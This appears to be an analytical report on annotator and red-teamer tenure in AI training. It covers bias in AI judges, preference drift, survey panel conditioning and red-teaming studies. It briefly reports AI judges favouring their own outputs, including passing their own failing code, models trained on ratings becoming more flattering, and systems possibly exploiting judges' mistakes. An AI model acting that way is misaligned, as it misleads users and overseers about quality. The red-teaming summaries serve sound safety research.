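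The study also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that often require judgment. Relative to a panel of five judges, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model overrated its own by nearly 11. The Llama models showed no such bias on HealthBench.

Predictability did not fully explain these results either. On the coding problems, judges still favoured their own answers among the most predictable quarter of texts. The bias depended on whether a judge recognised its own work. Judges were 1.88 times as likely to pass their own failing code as other models' when they correctly identified the code as theirs, but 0.72 times as likely when they didn't.

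A judge model's preference for familiar text resembles the way annotators can get used to a model's habits. But annotators' familiarity grows as they work, and the company can hire someone who doesn't have it. The judge's familiarity comes from its training, so it is present from the first item and doesn't change with use. Limiting how long the judge serves would therefore not reduce the preference, though choosing a judge from another model family might.

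The effect on training depends on which answers the company compares. If one comes from the new system and the other from a fixed reference system, a related judge may give the new system an unfair advantage. If both come from the new system, any bonus the judge gives its own family cancels out, but a preference for predictable text would still favour whichever answer was closer to what the judge might have written. Neither study trained a system on its judges' choices. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make systems exploit their judges' mistakes sooner, but leave this for future work.

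### Using AI judges alongside people

A frozen judge can help a company notice changes in its annotators. Suppose annotators preferred a model's answers 73 percent of the time in March and 62 percent in June, while a frozen judge preferred them 70 percent of the time in both months. The company would have a reason to look at its annotators first, although the judge might instead have missed a new fault in the June answers.

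AI judges can also help a company decide where to assign human annotators. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that human raters agreed with one another more when AI ratings clearly separated two responses. A company could assign fewer annotators to those pairs and more to pairs with close AI ratings. AI assistance with individual judgments may help newcomers most. In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters got better with practice, and AI assistance then no longer improved their work.

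Companies can combine many AI judgments with a few human ones. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, then corrects the judge's results. For example, if a judge approves 90 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones, and it approves 62 percent of a new batch, then 60 percent of the batch is good (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62). In some conditions, the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the human labels alone.

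The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. If an upgraded judge approves 30 percent of bad answers, it will approve 66 percent of that batch, and the old correction will estimate that about 66 percent of the answers are good, when the true share is 60 percent. To discover the mistake, the company needs to compare the new judge's verdicts with human labels. Li did this with anchor items that people had already labelled, and detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 simulated runs.

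Human labels also help a company decide whether to use an AI judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the model agrees with the rest better than that annotator does. If it usually does, the test supports using the model. But the test uses the current pool as its standard, so if long service has shifted the whole pool's taste, a judge with the same shifted taste will pass. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says replacing human raters may be appropriate for low-stakes, well-defined tasks, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

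A company that uses AI judges will therefore still need some annotators, though perhaps far fewer. Turnover has a larger effect on a small pool. If individual tastes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, replacing half of a ten-person pool typically moves its average by about 3 points. The company would be using those ten people to check every label its AI judge produces.

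## Whose judgment an annotator is meant to supply

A company has to decide whose judgment it is paying for before it can tell whether a change in an annotator is an error. An annotator might, after six months, start marking down answers that contain the phrase "studies show", which ordinary users don't notice. People can agree that this is what changed, yet someone who favours experience may think the annotator has learned to spot empty writing, while someone who favours rotation may think the annotator no longer reads as users do.

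Some evidence suggests that familiarity makes people notice such phrases. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to tell AI-written articles from human ones. The five who often used AI for writing caught 92.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones. The other four were close to guessing. The frequent users knew which words AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", although they were never told which of their answers were right. But one of them, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Anthropic's Claude, did worse when the AI articles came from Claude, wrongly flagging 30 percent of the human articles in that test.

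People can notice a phrase without disliking it, and Russell and colleagues did not ask which articles people preferred. The readers in Juzek and Ward's experiment slightly preferred text with more of the words AI overuses, so an annotator who marks such words down may be going against ordinary readers' taste.

### Three roles for an annotator

Steve Coyne, in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators that companies tend to confuse. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers don't have time to judge. They may supply evidence about some fact, including what a community prefers. Or they may have authority to decide on behalf of a population. Coyne uses the distinction to assess how companies hire, instruct and check annotators, but how long annotators should stay also depends on which role they have.

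If annotators apply the designers' judgment on their behalf, the designers can overrule them at any time. Coyne thinks this role suits matters of style, because no fact settles them and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. An annotator who marks down "studies show" has become more skilled if the designers would also cut the phrase, but is wrong if they would keep it, even if every user hates the phrase. The company should compare annotators' labels with the designers' own, and it has no reason to limit how long anyone serves while agreement stays high. Designers may also tire of a phrase after reading the model's answers all day, but in this role a dislike they share with their annotators is not an error.

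If annotators are instead meant to supply evidence about facts, they should judge the phrase "studies show" by whether the studies exist. An annotator who marks it down after finding no such studies is showing skill, even if few users would have noticed, but one who marks it down even when the answer cites sound research is biased. In this case, a company should keep annotators for as long as they remain accurate on answers whose errors it already knows.

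If annotators are meant to supply evidence about what users prefer, and users don't mind the phrase, the lower mark is misleading evidence. According to Coyne, an annotator can supply this kind of evidence by belonging to a group that represents the users or by being good at detecting what they think. Long service makes annotators less representative, since few users have spent six months comparing answers for a living, but it doesn't necessarily make them worse at detecting what users think. A veteran who can't stand "studies show" may still predict correctly that users won't care, provided the company asks for that prediction instead of the veteran's own preference.

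Agreement between annotators is a poor check on evidence about users' preferences, because users disagree with one another. Majority voting also exaggerates the more common preference. Coyne therefore recommends giving the reward model the share of annotators who chose each answer.

Authority depends on who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A company would have to choose its members at random or as a representative sample, and accept their decisions. He recommends this for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, but not for style. If a company let such a group decide about "studies show", the veteran's vote could not be wrong in the way a factual judgment can. But after six months of paid annotation, the veteran might no longer represent the public, which is an argument for fixed terms and fresh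 random selection, as with juries, and against removing people because they disagree with the company or with each other.

### Reflection or fatigue

A company that relies on annotators' own preferences also has to decide which changes in those preferences to follow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes changes that come from learning from changes in what a person values. If an annotator discovers that the model often writes "studies show" with no study behind it, the company has a reason to trust the newer judgment because it is better informed. It is less clear which preference should count when an annotator has only come to value plainer prose.

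Researchers call a change in an annotator's judgment legitimate if an AI system should follow it, and arbitrary if it comes from something like tiredness or a lapse of attention. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that philosophers still disagree about which changes are legitimate. Even with an agreed definition, a company would have to recognise legitimate changes when they happened.

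Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how hard that is. They asked people to imagine that only one kidney was available and choose which of two patients should receive it. Eight factors described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the factors shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

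Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. When a case was repeated, the 404 departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20 percent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight factors favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the factors were more evenly split. At 20 percent, they would be about as inconsistent as the ChatGPT users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

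Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor in each session. To measure how widely people spread that weight, they used entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is factor k's share of the total weight. Someone who weighs all eight factors equally scores ln 8, or about 2.08, and someone who uses only one scores 0.

The researchers split the participants at the median by how steady their answers were. Among the 196 with steadier answers, entropy tended to fall from session to session as they relied more on the factors that mattered most to them. The others showed no clear narrowing. The largest group among them, 153 people whose estimated weights were also unstable, kept using many factors but changed how much each one counted. So a company that tested annotators with repeated items and kept the consistent ones could end up with the people whose reasoning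 had narrowed most.

Models trained on the choices predicted those of the least stable group less accurately than those of the most stable group. The gap in error rate was 16 percentage points for models trained on each person separately and 5 points for a model trained on everyone's choices together. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person departs at random from a usual choice one time in five, even a perfect model of the usual choice will be wrong one time in five. But for the least stable group, models trained on a single session also tended to be less accurate on later choices, which suggests that some people's standards were changing.

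The narrowing could be legitimate or arbitrary. Suppose a participant first considers years of life gained, children and waiting time, but by the fifth session considers only years gained. If the participant is tired and saving effort, the company should train on the earlier choices. If the participant has thought about it and concluded that only years gained should count, the choices would be exactly the same, but the company should train on the later ones. Averaging the sessions could produce a rule that the participant never held. Response times wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, since using one factor is quicker whatever the reason. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as record their choices.

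These were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over two weeks, so the percentages may not apply to professional annotators, but the difficulty of interpretation does. A company can't tell from a record of lower marks for "studies show" whether the annotator has thought about the phrase or is using it to reject answers without reading them.

Sometimes an annotator may have had no preference to change. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a set of ratings that 1,500 people gave to chatbots in 2023. One person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced in one case and evasive in the other. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points.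 They judged that in 57 percent of these cases, the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. They selected the cases because the ratings differed, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that a veteran who dislikes "studies show" may have had no earlier opinion of the phrase.

### What people still wanted two years later

People's views appear more stable over much longer intervals, at least on broad principles. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants after about 22 months. In 2023, each had written a short description of how an AI should behave. When shown these descriptions again, 92 percent agreed that they still represented their preferences. When given the chance to edit them, 46.8 percent did, mostly in small ways. Of 20 themes identified in the descriptions, only the wish for personalised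 guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2 to 49.8 percent of participants.

Over the same period, the share who used AI every day rose from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, so experience with chatbots doesn't seem to overturn what people broadly want from them. However, the people who returned may have had steadier views than those who didn't, and agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than writing the same one again.

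The old ratings also remained useful. Kirk and colleagues trained a small Llama model on everyone's ratings from 2023, then had the returning participants compare opening answers from four models blind. Participants chose the trained model's answer 28.5 percent of the time and the original Llama's 22.0 percent. They chose a version that also learned each person's own past ratings only slightly more often, at 31.8 percent. Much of the advantage of training on everyone's ratings came from longer answers, so that advantage is weak evidence that people's subtler preferences had lasted.

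Broad principles are a poor guide to such tastes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what the original participants said mattered to them with the answers they rated highly. Longer answers received higher ratings. Participants' requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how much they rewarded length, but their relative priorities among seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not. An annotator could therefore want honest, helpful answers for years while completely changing their mind about whether an answer should include the phrase "studies show".

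Users also gain experience. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with AI, so a system that fits their preferences at one moment may not fit what they value in the longer term. Daily users may tire of the same phrases that veteran annotators do, so the company has to choose which users it wants its annotators to represent before it can say whether a veteran is biased.

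A company may not want to give users everything they rate highly. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to more flattering answers, and that training on people's ratings made the models more flattering. An annotator who has learned to mark down flattery will predict those ratings badly, but may suit a company that has decided flattery is bad for its users.

### When one project mixes the roles

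Real annotators, however, rarely have just one of these roles. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this doesn't make clear whether they should apply company policy, their own views or community standards. In an early Anthropic project, researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves but also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which may have brought the workers' judgments closer to the researchers'. When annotators judge truth, tone and harm together with one click, it isn't obvious which advice about tenure a company should follow.

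Some of these roles can be combined coherently. A jury has authority partly because its members are likely to get the facts right, and if designers want whatever users want, annotators who follow users' tastes are also doing what the designers ask. But a company can't select annotators for agreeing with its staff and then claim that they speak for the public.

For the incoherent mixtures, Coyne proposes splitting the task and recruiting, instructing and checking annotators separately for each part. Specialists could check whether the studies behind "studies show" exist, and stay as long as they are accurate. People trained on the company's style guide could judge the wording. The company could ask a regularly changing group of users which answer they would rather receive. The veteran's dislike of the phrase would then affect only the labels for wording, where the designers could overrule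 it.

Splitting the task costs more, and somebody still has to decide what happens when specialists reject an answer that users like. Coyne leaves open how much weight each group should have. People may also struggle to judge one quality at a time. Chen and colleagues found that participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, so a separate question about accuracy could still measure a preference for longer answers unless annotators have to look up the facts.

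## Separating the effects of tenure, drop-out and real change

When a company's veteran annotators approve more answers than newcomers do, long service may have made them lenient, but selective drop-out or a change in recruitment could also explain the gap. US government statisticians have had a similar problem with the unemployment rate since at least the 1950s.

### The gap in the US unemployment survey

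The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS). Every month, Census Bureau interviewers ask roughly 60,000 households about work on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A household answers for four months in a row, has eight months off, and then answers for another four. Each month's sample therefore contains eight groups, one for each interview from the first to the eighth. Two groups leave each month and two others take their place, so three-quarters of the sample stays the same, as Cheng, Larsen and Wakim explain in *Comparisons of CPS Unemployment Estimates by Rotation Panel*.

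Each of the eight groups is meant to represent the whole country, so all should show about the same unemployment rate. But *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) reports that in the first half of 2014 the rate was 7.5 percent in the first group and 6.1 percent in the last, compared with an official rate of 6.5 percent. Chance doesn't explain such gaps. Cheng and colleagues compared first and fifth interviews over the 60 months from 2006 to 2010, and the first gave the higher unemployment estimate in 55 of them.

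The eight groups report nearly the same number of people in work, but they differ in how they describe people without a job. In later interviews, fewer people report having looked for work. People without a job count as unemployed only if they are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks (or are waiting to return after a layoff). The rest are outside the labor force and don't affect the unemployment rate.

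Bailar documented the gap in 1975, using data from 1968 to 1972. Solon showed in 1986 that the bias from long service is closer to a percentage of the rate than to a fixed number of points. A fixed bias would cancel out in comparisons between months, but a proportional one distorts changes as well as levels. If a group reports 95 percent of the true rate, a rise from 5 to 10 percent will appear as a rise from 4.75 to 9.5 percent.

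The gap has also grown. The average rate was 7.3 percent in the first group and 6.8 percent in the last between 1976 and 1980, and 9.3 and 8.3 percent between 2009 and 2013. Krueger and colleagues divided each group's rate by the average of all eight and fitted a straight line to the results. Until 1993, each further interview lowered the rate by about 0.8 percent of that average. From 1994, when BLS introduced a redesigned survey, each one lowered it by about 1.9 percent.

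### The role of non-response

After the redesign, interviewers used computers much more, asked some questions in new words, and could fill in some details from the previous month's answers. The share of eligible households that gave no interview also rose by about two percentage points and later kept rising. Krueger and colleagues estimate that non-response could account for up to 45 percent of the jump in the gap. According to Okubo, their estimate in the version published in 2017 is more than a third. Krueger and colleagues caution that non-response and the gap rising together doesn't prove that one caused the other.

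Williams and Mallows showed in 1970 that non-response could create a gap even if everyone told the truth at every interview. Their less obvious finding was that following the same people doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 100 are unemployed in any month. Between two interviews, 50 of the unemployed find work and 50 other people lose their jobs. Everyone answers the first interview, and everyone except a fifth of the unemployed answers the second. Among the 980 people who answer both, unemployment falls from 9.2 to 8.2 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent in both months. This happens because people who have just lost their jobs are more likely to miss the second interview than people who have just found work.

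Krueger and colleagues separated people who answered all eight interviews from people who missed at least one. After the redesign, the line became steeper by 0.25 for those who answered every interview and by 0.62 for those who missed any, so the gap grew mainly in the second group. But people who answered every interview already had a large gap before the redesign. Their measured unemployment was 8.5 percent above its average at the first interview and 2.5 percent below it at the eighth. Non-response may therefore explain much of the growth in the gap without explaining why a gap existed before the redesign.

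Other countries' surveys suggest that repeated interviews don't always produce a gap. Canadians answer for six months in a row, and Krueger and colleagues found no tendency for their measured unemployment to fall. Non-response in Canada was only about 5 percent in 2005. But in the UK, where far more households fail to respond, Krueger and colleagues found a gap less than half the size of the American one. This is hard to explain by non-response alone, and they think the design of each survey matters too. Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott (2022) also give reason to doubt that explanation, because they found that a tripling within a decade in the share of US households refusing to take part had little effect on the measured unemployment rate.

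The groups also answer under different conditions. The Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse* notes that interviewers usually visit in person for the first and fifth interviews and telephone for the others. A company faces a similar problem when it compares veterans with newcomers if it gives veterans the hardest cases or has a trainer sit with newcomers.

### Whether the same people change their answers

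Ahn and Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment*, argue that most of the gap is due to conditioning. In their data from 2001 to 2020, the unemployment rate averaged 6.7 percent at the first interview and 5.8 percent at the eighth. Among people who answered both the first and second interviews, it fell from 6.50 to 6.23 percent. The same pattern appeared among people whom interviewers had missed the first time, and each group's measured unemployment was highest the first time its members answered, regardless of when they started.

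Krueger and colleagues had rejected this explanation because the gap was large among people who had been out of work for less than five weeks. Those people had hardly had time to answer questions about their job search before, so repeated questioning couldn't have changed their answers.

According to Ahn and Hamilton, recorded length of unemployment is a poor guide to how often someone has answered the questions. People give their own figure at the first interview. Since 1994, when a person is unemployed in two consecutive months, interviewers haven't asked for the figure again, and a computer adds four or five weeks to the earlier one. Anyone recorded as unemployed for less than five weeks at the second interview therefore can't have been unemployed at the first. The records contain 39,000 people with less than five weeks of unemployment at the first interview and 30,000 at the second, while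 the number with 5 to 14 weeks rises from 28,000 to 34,000. Much of the apparent fall in new unemployment thus comes from moving people into a longer category.

Their own comparison of the same people has the weakness that Williams and Mallows identified. Ahn and Hamilton estimate that an unemployed person has a 9.0 percent chance of being missing the next month, and an employed person 6.6 percent. So some of the fall from 6.50 to 6.23 percent could be due to who answered the second time.

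Other evidence suggests that missing people don't explain the whole fall. In later interviews, more people say they are retired or disabled, but they are also more likely to be back in the labor force a month later than people who say so at the first interview. Some were probably looking for work all along. People who answer for themselves account for half the observations but two-thirds of the gap, which fits the idea that some are embarrassed to keep reporting a failed search. Ahn and Hamilton therefore treat first-interview answers as the best baseline. Correcting for the gap between groups raises the average unemployment rate by 0.6 percentage points, and correcting for missing people adds another 0.3.

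Their case for conditioning is strong, but it took two decades of records, and they still had to choose which interview to trust. Krueger and colleagues had left that choice open because they had no independent, unbiased measure of unemployment to compare with the groups. An AI company that sees only a gap between veterans and newcomers knows much less. The attentive veterans in the Austrian panel, for example, may have been attentive from the start, while less attentive people dropped out.

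### An 8-point gap between annotators

Suppose a company hires a cohort of annotators and has them decide whether each answer in a fixed set is acceptable. They approve 55 percent. Half of them leave within six months. The company finds from its records that the people who left had approved 50 percent at the start, while the people who stayed had approved 60 percent.

After six months, the stayers judge the same answers again and approve 63 percent. The company also hires a new cohort, which approves 55 percent. A manager comparing the two rates might conclude that six months of work makes annotators 8 percentage points more lenient.

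But the stayers were already 5 points more lenient than their cohort when they started. Only the rise from 60 to 63 percent happened while they worked:

63 − 55 = (60 − 55) + (63 − 60) = 5 + 3

Selective drop-out accounts for 5 of the 8 points of drift. Conditioning accounts for the other 3, provided that the company recruited both cohorts in the same way and nothing else changed how people judge these answers. If the manager replaces everyone every six months to prevent the drift, most of what the policy is meant to prevent is a change in who remains in the pool, not in how individual evaluators judge.

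The two effects can also cancel each other out. If the stayers had instead become 5 points stricter, they would have approved 55 percent, the same as the newcomers. The company would have seen no gap and might have concluded that long service had no effect.

Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I Use a Panel?*, set out this split formally. The split assumes what they call stationarity, meaning that drop-out has the same effect on the average at both dates. In the example, people who stay are 5 points more lenient than their whole cohort at the start, and the company assumes they would still be 5 points more lenient six months later if the work had not changed them.

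Without that assumption, the new cohort's 55 percent is very weak evidence of what the stayers would have approved. The stayers might have approved 100 percent and the leavers 10 percent, or the reverse, and the average would be 55 percent either way. Under the method of Das and colleagues, the effect of conditioning could therefore be anything from −37 points (63 − 100) to +53 points (63 − 10).

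Those extremes are far-fetched, but the range narrows quickly when fewer people leave. If only a tenth of the cohort had left, with the same 63 and 55 percent, the conditioning effect would be between about 2 and 13 points. The company would then know, without assuming anything about the leavers, that long service had made the stayers more lenient.

Das and colleagues found both situations in a Dutch internet panel. Of the people who had answered the question before, 16.5 percent had heard of the pensions foundation Stichting Pensioenkijker, compared with 11.3 percent of new recruits. Only 10.7 percent of the original sample had dropped out, so the effect of the earlier interview had to lie between 3.9 and 15.9 points, which was significantly above zero. The gap was slightly larger, at 6.2 points, for a question about the bacterium campylobacter, but 18.8 percent had dropped out. The effect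 could therefore lie anywhere between 1.1 and 24.3 points, and the lower end of that range was not significantly different from zero. A company may learn more by persuading some of the evaluators who leave to judge the old answers again than by recruiting a larger new cohort.

Even a government can find it hard to recruit both cohorts in the same way. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, studied the CPS after the US government shutdown of autumn 2025. Households that entered after the shutdown answered less often than the earlier trend predicted, while those that had entered before it tended to answer more often. By February 2026, these differences had offset each other, so the overall response rate looked normal.

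Households in their second round of interviews were 1.9 percentage points more likely to respond than new households in their first. Before the shutdown, response rates in the two rounds did not differ significantly, so the gap may not be due to experience. The date of entry seems to have mattered, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau sent no letters before the November interviews. An AI company could see a similar gap between two cohorts of evaluators if it changed vendors, raised its pay or rewrote its job advertisement between hiring them.

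### Why dates cannot settle the matter

A company could not avoid these assumptions by collecting more data. Even if it hired a cohort every month and had all its annotators judge the same answers every month, it would still need them to estimate separate effects for entry date, tenure and calendar date. An entry-date effect is a difference between people hired at different times, such as January and March. A calendar effect is a change in how everyone judges in a given month, perhaps because of new guidelines or a change in public taste.

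The trouble is that any two of these determine the third. Someone who joined in January and is in the third month of service must be working in March. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, works out what follows from this. Suppose nobody leaves and the company records these approval rates:

| Cohort | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in January | 55% | 56% | 57% |
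| Joined in February | | 55% | 56% |
| Joined in March | | | 55% |

The table fits at least two explanations equally well. The more obvious one is that each month of service makes annotators 1 point more lenient. The other is that service has no effect, but everyone becomes 1 point more lenient each month because the guidelines loosen, and each new cohort is 1 point stricter than the one before. Under the second explanation, the February cohort starts at 55 percent because the looser guidelines add a point and its own strictness takes one away.

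In general, let e be the date when a cohort joined, t the current date, and s = t − e + 1 its tenure. Okubo writes a cohort's average answer as

μ(e, t) = α(t) + g(e) + τ(s)

where α is the calendar effect, g the entry-date effect and τ the effect of tenure. For any number m, add m(s − 1) to τ, add m(e − e₀) to g, and subtract m(t − e₀) from α, where e₀ is the first cohort's entry date. The three changes cancel out, since s − 1 = t − e, so every average stays the same. Another year of data, or a thousand more annotators, would not show which value of m is right.

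The company can still find out whether the effect of service is slowing down, though not how large it is. Suppose annotators become 3 points more lenient in their second month and 1 point more in their third. The company can't tell from its data whether this happened or whether they became 2 points more lenient and then stopped changing, but in both cases the second change is 2 points smaller than the first.

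Even that depends on the hiring schedule. If the company hires only every fourth month, any pattern in the tenure effect that repeats every four months will fall in the same calendar months for every cohort, so it can't be distinguished from a calendar effect. Hiring at uneven intervals, for example in months 1, 4 and 9, removes this particular problem if the company follows the cohorts for long enough.

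Breaks in service also help. During the CPS's eight-month gap, time passes but households give no interviews. Okubo shows that, if recruitment is continuous, such a schedule can distinguish an effect that grows by the same amount with each interview from one that grows by the same amount with each month, which an unbroken monthly schedule can't do. The company would need to record how much work people had done as well as when they joined. After the shutdown, according to BLS, households due to start in October 2025 were recorded in November as being in their second month, although nobody had contacted them in October. An annotator who joined in March and got no tasks until May would likewise look more experienced than they were if the company recorded only the joining date.

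A company can't find the size of the effect without making an assumption. It could assume that successive cohorts are alike, which rules out the second explanation of the table. If it assumes only that each month's recruits differ from the previous month's by no more than 0.2 points, the effect of service must be between 0.8 and 1.2 points a month. It could instead assume that conditioning stops after, say, a year, so that any later trend among veterans must be an effect of calendar time. The data can't confirm such a plateau, because a steady trend in the effect of service would look the same in them.

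A company can partly check whether its cohorts are alike by comparing their education, first language, or scores on factual questions before they start work. But cohorts that match on all of these may still differ in taste. The company can't settle this by comparing their first judgments of a chatbot's tone, because public taste may have changed between the dates the cohorts started.

### Study designs that help

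The best way to make cohorts alike is to randomize when people start. A company could recruit 200 annotators at once and randomly assign 100 to start now and 100 to start in six months. It would then have both groups judge the same answers on the same day. Both groups would have answered the same advertisement and passed the same screening test, so a difference in recruitment could not explain a gap between their judgments.

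Randomised start dates don't solve the drop-out problem, because the early group has had six months to quit. If its members left in the same way as in the example, the remaining ones would approve 63 percent and the new starters 55 percent, and selection would again account for 5 of the 8 points. Some of the late group may also take other jobs while they wait. The company should therefore try to get everyone in both groups to judge the test answers, including people who have left.

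It can also randomise the work itself, as Pew did when it sent extra news surveys to most of its panel. In one chapter of *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, Halpern-Manners (2013) randomly gave members of an internet panel different sets of questions, then asked the full set a month or a year later. Earlier questions tended to affect the answers most when the surveys were close together. An annotator's tasks usually come much closer together, but this experiment concerned people's reports of their own behaviour, so the result may not carry over to judgments of a model's answers.

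A company that can't randomise can hire a fresh cohort and have it judge the same answers as the veterans on the same day. This removes any difference due to the model or the date, but leaves the whole 8-point gap. The company can divide that gap between tenure and drop-out only if it knows how the veterans judged when they started and assumes that the fresh cohort is like the one the veterans joined with.

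It could also wait to see who stays in the new cohort, then compare only the people who stayed from each cohort. Halpern-Manners did this with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults that in 2006 began interviewing people up to three times, two years apart. The comparison used 2008 answers from 1,536 people who had joined in 2006 and 1,581 who had just joined. Everyone in both groups had completed at least two interviews, which for the newcomers meant returning in 2010.

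Of 297 questions, 35 showed a difference at the 5 percent significance level and 21 at the 1 percent level, compared with about 15 and 3 expected by chance. So earlier participation probably did change some answers, though most questions showed no clear effect. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) reached the same conclusion in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*. *Panel Conditioning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* reports that among 10,416 people who completed all four interviews about their spending, answers didn't get worse and tended to improve.

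In the annotation example, the company would wait six months, see which members of the new cohort had stayed, and look up how they judged on their first day. If their first-day figure was 60 percent, comparing it with 63 percent gives the correct difference, 3 points. But the method fails if different kinds of people leave the two cohorts. Halpern-Manners tested for this using characteristics such as age, income and health, and found no significant difference, but the cohorts could still have differed in something the survey didn't measure.

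It can also fail if people leave because of how they feel at the time. Suppose annotators quit in the month they get sick of the model. On the day of the comparison, the veteran group has already lost everyone who is sick of the model that month. The new group has lost only those who will be sick of it six months later, and still includes some who dislike it today. The veterans would look more lenient even if the work had changed nobody, for the same reason that unemployment fell among the 980 people who answered twice.

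The simplest design is to have the same annotators judge old outputs again. Because the outputs and the annotators are the same, neither a change in the model nor ordinary selective drop-out can explain the rise from 60 to 63 percent. New guidelines or a change in public taste still could. Some annotators may also repeat their first choices from memory, which would make conditioning look smaller than it is. Having a fresh cohort judge the same outputs on the same day would help separate the effects of guidelines and taste from conditioning, as long as the company recruited that cohort in the same way.

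Even a reliable estimate of 3 points would apply only to the annotators who stayed. The people who left may have been those the work was changing most, and some may have left for that reason. If the company raised pay so that nearly everyone stayed for a year, the average effect of long service could be larger than 3 points or in the opposite direction. Inviting former annotators back for a day would show how they judge now, but not how they would have judged after another six months of work.

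## Whether long service helps or hinders red-teamers

Red-teamers need to find failures that nobody has found before, whereas annotators need to keep a steady average. Two red-teamers who each find ten failures reveal twenty weaknesses to the company if their lists don't overlap, but only ten if the lists are identical. The team's value therefore depends on its coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible failures its members find between them. It also depends on severity, since one conversation in which a model gives usable instructions for a weapon can outweigh a hundred rude replies.

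A red-teamer's value depends on what the rest of the team can already find. Suppose a team can already find 12 kinds of failure. A veteran who finds 11 of those and one new kind adds less than a newcomer who finds only four kinds, three of them new.

People who favour long service expect veterans to know a model's likely weaknesses and to notice when a nearly harmful answer is worth pursuing. People who favour rotation expect veterans to return to the kinds of failure they have found before and miss the rest. Both could be right about the same veteran, who might find more failures per day than a newcomer but fewer new kinds.

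### What red-teaming exercises show about individuals

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed record of red-teaming at Anthropic. It covers 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowd workers to get harmful answers from the company's models. Workers could do as many tasks as they liked, and about 50 of them made 80 percent of the attempts. Those 50 averaged roughly 620 attempts each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30, so losing one of the most active workers would remove as many attempts as losing about 22 of the others.

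Losing a prolific veteran might reduce the number of attacks more than the variety of failures found, because some workers produced many attempts by making small changes to a single template. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues note that this rewards speed. A veteran who repeats old attacks may be responding sensibly to the pay, in which case replacing the veteran would not help for long.

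Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each person was at getting harmful answers, allowing for differences between the models attacked, and found that some were much better than others. But they did not compare early attempts with later ones, so it is unclear whether the best red-teamers improved with practice or were good from the start. Hata and colleagues found that the Mechanical Turk workers they followed already differed in accuracy in their first few tasks.

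Even this many attempts by crowd workers missed some successful kinds of attack that Anthropic's own staff found when they tested the models informally. None of the crowd's attempts involved writing harmful code, although the models' training data included code. The staff knew the models better, which supports the case for experience, but they also had different expertise and didn't have to follow the crowd workers' instructions.

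Red-teamers can start both improving and repeating themselves within an hour. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom many employers look down on. The participants had 45 minutes to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful. Most struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, but they also tended to reuse whatever had worked. One participant took the same general approach in five of eight attempts.

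On ten-point scales, participants gave average ratings of 8.40 for effort and 7.00 for mental demand, and their distress rose during the session. People who find a task this hard have a good reason to stick with a method that works. But these participants don't seem to have run out of ideas, since 14 of the 20 said the session was too short.

Many of those ideas came from participants' own experience of discrimination. One participant based an attempt on what other tutors had said about parents who wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. Years of red-teaming would not give someone else that experience, so a company may widen its coverage more by recruiting different kinds of people than by changing how long they stay.

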